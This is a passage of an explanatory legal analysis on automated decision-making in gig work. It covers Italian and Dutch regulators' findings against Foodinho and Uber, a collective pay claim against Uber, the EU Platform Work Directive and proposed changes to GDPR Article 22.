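The company again denied making solely automated decisions. As evidence of "significant" human supervision of the score, it cited the number of times staff had manually increased the capacity of a time slot. Adding capacity makes more work available to riders, but it doesn't involve checking whether a particular rider's score is right. The risk team's work, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had dismissed as symbolic, likewise involved no assessment of the person concerned. The Garante found that Foodinho's privacy notice was wrong to deny automated decisions, given how the company awarded slots, assigned orders and blocked accounts.

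The notice also wrongly stated that Foodinho could receive riders' positions only during the hours when they were making deliveries. The GPS kept running when the app was in the background and, until 22 August 2023, even when the rider had not opened the app.

### Had Foodinho complied with the first order?

The inspections for the second case took place between December 2022 and July 2023, after the Milan judgment annulled the 2021 order and before the Court of Cassation restored it. This makes it harder to accuse Foodinho of defying an order in force. But the order's deadlines had expired in late 2021, several months before the annulment, and the GDPR applied throughout.

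By 2023 Foodinho had changed the score so that it had four components and refusing an order no longer lowered it. In Florence the number of deliveries counted for 45%, customer ratings for 33%, work in high-demand slots for 17% and missed shifts for 5%. Customer ratings therefore had more than twice their previous weight, although the Garante had specifically warned about unfair ratings. The software also rescaled riders' scores within each city. If the lowest score was 4 out of 5 and the highest was 5, the rider with a 4 ended up with 0. Riders could therefore lose their place in the queue just because others had improved. Foodinho said in 2024 that it intended to drop this step.

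There is much less sign of compliance elsewhere. In December 2022 Foodinho still denied in its privacy notice that it made automated decisions, which the Garante had found to be false in 2021. The Garante had also criticised Foodinho for keeping maps of riders' routes for ten months without a good reason, but Foodinho later said that ten months had proved too short and that it could keep location data for up to ten years. It did not produce an impact assessment for the score and location tracking until February 2024, after the Garante had charged it a second time.

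At the July 2023 inspection, Foodinho's representatives could not explain a "rating" that the company's systems sent to the riders' app. The company later said that it was left over from an old version and was set to 4.5 for everyone. The value was harmless, but the representatives' inability to explain it raises doubts about whether Foodinho understood its parent company's software well enough to check it for errors, as the 2021 order required.

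In 2024 the Garante ordered Foodinho to have trained staff check the algorithm's decisions. This demands more than the 2021 order, under which a rider first had to ask for human intervention. Checking blocked accounts looks feasible, because there are about 150 blocks a day (53,861 a year). But Jarvis assigns orders within seconds, and staff could hardly assess each one before a rider sets off. They could examine samples and complaints, which would help to find faults in the algorithm but would come too late for a rider who had already missed an order.

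## The 2026 fine on Uber, the collective claim over pay, and the new rules

The AP's fine on Uber stems from a complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed on behalf of the 171 French drivers with the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020 and added to in 2021. According to CNIL, the drivers objected to how little Uber told them about their data, to transfers of that data outside the EU, and to automated decisions that cut them off from the platform. The AP, as lead authority, dealt with these issues separately. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 over the information given to drivers and €290 million in 2024 over the transfers. It decided on the automated blocks on 17 August 2026 and announced four days later that it had fined Uber B.V. and its American parent €824,990,000.

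### What the AP found

The decision covers conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and also blocked those with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The AP found that Uber had breached Article 22 and told drivers too little about the automated decisions, which Article 13 requires a company to explain when it collects personal data.

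*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling based on the decision, describes two of the suspicions that led to a block: that a driver had taken an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare, and that a driver had accepted trips without intending to complete them. Software can measure a detour or count abandoned trips, but it has to infer that the detour was unnecessary or that the driver never meant to finish the trip. A person who asked the driver might well reach a different conclusion.

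The public summaries do not show how the AP dealt with the exceptions in Article 22(2), or whether Uber relied on them. The published grounds mainly concern whether the blocks were fully automated and whether drivers could understand and challenge them, as Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026) notes. Other platforms would have to stop blocking accounts automatically if the AP held that a fraud block can never be necessary for a driver's contract, but they could still argue that it is necessary if Uber never raised the point.

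Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The maximum fine, 4% of turnover, was therefore about €1.78 billion. The AP's €825 million fine was 46% of that maximum, or 1.85% of turnover. The GDPR bases the maximum on turnover in the financial year before the fine, not in the years of the violation, so a slow investigation of a growing company raises it. The AP has not said how much of the fine was for the automated decisions and how much was for the missing information.

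### Uber's defence

Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. The point about brevity had persuaded the Amsterdam District Court in 2021. But the AP concluded that even temporary blocks had a significant effect, because drivers could not earn through Uber while blocked. Judges could resolve this disagreement in Uber's appeal. Temporary blocks affect far more drivers than permanent deactivation does.

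The second part is consistent with the AP's findings as CNIL describes them, because for suspected fraud those findings cover only temporary blocks. But Uber also says it never automated permanent deactivations, while the AP found that software had sometimes permanently removed drivers for low ratings. Records of individual cases should settle this by showing whether an employee took part before the account was closed.

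Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, Sterling reports. If that year was typical, the total for 2018 to 2022 would be about 630. But this excludes drivers the software blocked on suspicion of fraud, probably a much larger group, and the AP has not published its own count. When setting a fine, a regulator must weigh the number of people affected along with other factors, such as the seriousness and duration of the violation. A low number is therefore a reason to reduce the fine, but not to overturn the finding.

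ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes Uber as saying that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) had "examined historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The AP agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber added that its safeguards include human reviews and a chance to appeal, but the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the cases should have been "looked at first by a human being".

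### No review and symbolic review

The AP had an easier question to answer than the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which had to decide in 2023 whether the risk team's work was more than symbolic. The AP found a "complete absence of human intervention", in CNIL's words. An investigator can establish that by tracing what happened between the software's alert and the block, without having to assess how qualified any reviewers were or how often they disagreed with the software.

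A finding that no one took part in a decision is harder for a company to contest, since it cannot point to protocols or a second signature. Uber can only argue that someone did take part, that the effects were minor or that an exception applied. But the fine is less useful as a precedent, because a platform can respond by having an employee approve every block, and the decision does not establish how much that employee has to do. The AP's guidance on meaningful human intervention covers this, but no fine on Uber has yet tested it.

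The European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October 2026 that Uber had appealed and that no court had made a final decision. Uber is also still contesting the two previous fines. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, almost 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced until then had been annulled or was under challenge. That figure combines cases companies have won with cases still open, so we can't tell from it how likely Uber is to succeed.

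The drivers need a separate claim to get any money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that had helped the French drivers request their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action for compensation.

### The collective claim over pay

A different group, the non-profit foundation Stichting WIE International, went to court first. Its director is James Farrar, one of the leaders of the earlier Amsterdam cases. *Uber drivers launch group action targeting black box pay algorithm* (van der Luit-Drummond, 2026) reported on 2 September that drivers from seven European countries had launched a collective action against Uber, with the foundation as claimant. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told its members in *Invitation : Online workshop* (2025) that the foundation had sent Uber a formal letter in November 2025 demanding an end to AI-driven dynamic pay.

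Uber used to pay drivers fixed rates for time and distance. In 2020 it began replacing these with a price it set before each trip, and in 2022 it also made its commission variable in the UK, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*. The foundation also argues that Uber, which used to allocate rides mainly by a driver's location and estimated arrival time, now uses a much more complex system (TaxiPoint, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, 2026).

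The claim before the Amsterdam District Court covers everyone who has completed at least one Uber ride since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. The court's website carries an extract of the summons, Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, which sets out three complaints:

- Uber's software decides what each ride pays and which driver gets it, without human involvement and without a valid exception, in breach of Article 22.
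- Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a legal basis, and told drivers too little about it.
- Uber sent drivers' data to the United States from 6 August 2021 to 27 November 2023 without the required safeguards.

The foundation wants the court to declare all of this unlawful, order Uber to stop the first two practices, and make it destroy the personal data it has used for its pay and allocation models. It seeks compensation for lost income and for the stress and uncertainty of working under constant surveillance. It also asks for the amount by which Uber unjustly enriched itself, or for Uber's profits. That could help if individual losses prove hard to calculate, because the court would look at what Uber gained.

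The 2023 appeal rulings help the foundation's case because the court already classed pricing and matching as automated decisions. But an order to stop also depends on whether an exception applies. Uber could argue that it has to automate prices to perform its contracts, because staff could not assess every ride.

The foundation can answer that Uber managed for years with fixed rates, but a computer applied those rates too. If every automatically calculated fare violated Article 22, the old system that drivers want back violated it as well. The foundation therefore has to explain what makes dynamic pay different. Its most promising argument is probably that the software profiles drivers and uses those profiles to determine what they can earn, whereas the old rates were the same for everyone and easy to check.

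Causation may be even harder to prove. The GDPR compensates people for damage that a violation caused, and the Court of Justice has held that a violation alone is not enough. If a manager at Uber had reviewed and approved the same lower fares, the driver would have earned just as little without any solely automated decision. To recover the lost income, the foundation has to persuade the court to compare dynamic pay with the old rates rather than with an equally low fare that Uber could have set lawfully.

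Uber has "categorically rejected the allegations", according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026).

### The estimates of lost income

The foundation commissioned the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses for the pay claim. Oxera used data on completed rides that the foundation had obtained through requests under the right of access. The annual figures in the table come from the extract of the summons, and the hourly figures come from TaxiPoint.

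| | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the dataset who lost income | 48% | 66.7% |
| Their average loss per year | €7,508 | £5,337 |
| Their average loss per hour, after inflation | €7.15 | £3.44 |

The averages cover only drivers who lost income. A narrow majority of drivers in the Dutch dataset did not, and the published figures do not show whether those drivers gained or how much, so we cannot use them to determine whether Uber drivers as a whole became poorer. If the yearly and hourly losses were calculated on the same basis, they would imply about 1,050 working hours a year in the Netherlands and 1,550 in the UK, which is plausible for a mix of part-time and full-time drivers.

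Oxera calls its report preliminary, with good reason. Drivers who request their data may be more dissatisfied with their pay than other drivers, so the dataset may overstate how many lost money. The hourly figures also count pay that lagged inflation as a loss, and inflation was unusually high in 2022 and 2023. More drivers competing for the same passengers would reduce hourly earnings under any pricing system. Uber has data on all its drivers and could test these explanations, but it has an interest in the result too.

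Drivers pay nothing to take part. Innsworth Capital, a litigation funder, covers the costs and can receive up to 25% of a driver's compensation as a success fee, or 22.5% for union members. Worker Info Exchange International says it will ask for Uber to pay this. If the request fails, a British driver who won £5,337 could lose up to £1,334 to the fee, plus a share of the costs.

### The Platform Work Directive

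EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) into national law. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker equally. It makes no exception for contracts or consent. It also applies however long a suspension lasts, so Uber's argument about brief suspensions would fail.

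Article 11 of the directive also gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes *or supports*. Uber would therefore have to explain its decision even to a driver it had interviewed, like the one who lost in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. When a platform blocks an account, it must give written reasons by the day the block takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it can't.

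The requirement for a human decision could still lead to token approvals. The directive requires that the people who oversee automated systems have the competence, training and authority to override them, and it protects them from dismissal for doing so. But it sets no minimum for what a person must examine before blocking an account. Courts will probably have to ask the same questions about those employees as the Court of Appeal asked about the risk team in Kraków.

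The directive requires less for pay. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of the systems that set prices and assign work, and the relative importance of those parameters. At least every two years, they must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how those systems affect workers. The directive does not require a person to approve each fare. Uber could cite this as evidence that EU lawmakers accept automated pricing. The foundation could reply that the directive adds to the GDPR and does not authorise anything the GDPR prohibits.

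These rules on algorithms also protect self-employed people, which is important because a Dutch court has ruled that Uber drivers can be self-employed. One significant gap is that Article 11, which covers explanations and reviews, does not apply to workers who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. Some self-employed drivers may be business users. They would keep the right to have a person decide whether to block them, but would have to challenge a block through the 2019 regulation's own complaints procedure.

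A directive binds governments, and workers generally cannot invoke it directly against a private company. Where a country has missed the deadline, drivers still have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The GDPR itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may take solely automated decisions. According to PPC Land, a company could rely on contractual necessity even if a person could have taken the same decision. In August 2026 the package was still a proposal and needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

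The change would remove the best argument against automatic fraud blocks, which is that staff could check the accounts the software has flagged. PPC Land suggests that the case against Uber would have looked different under the new text. The analysis would have changed, but perhaps not the outcome, because Uber would still have had to show that the contract required these blocks, and its failure to inform drivers would still have been a violation.

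The directive would still require a human to decide on account blocks in the EU. The proposal would matter more for pay and ride allocation, where the directive does not require a human decision. Under the proposal, a platform could defend automated pricing without proving that no human alternative existed.

### British drivers after the 2025 Act

The UK has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets a company take most significant decisions by software alone if it informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and offers human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone. These limits could matter when an app blocks a driver after a failed facial recognition check.

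For an ordinary fraud flag, a British driver can therefore no longer argue under UK law that the platform needed an exception before its software blocked the account. The driver is left with the right to a review afterwards. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a platform cannot avoid offering that review by having an employee approve the block without examining it.

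British Uber drivers may be able to avoid the weaker UK rules. The EU's GDPR applies to data processed in the context of a company's EU establishment, wherever the people concerned live. Stichting WIE International bases its claim on this provision, arguing that Uber B.V., which is in Amsterdam, is jointly responsible for British drivers' data. If the court agrees, those drivers could still rely on the original Article 22 against Uber. Couriers whose platform handles their data only in the UK would not have that option.
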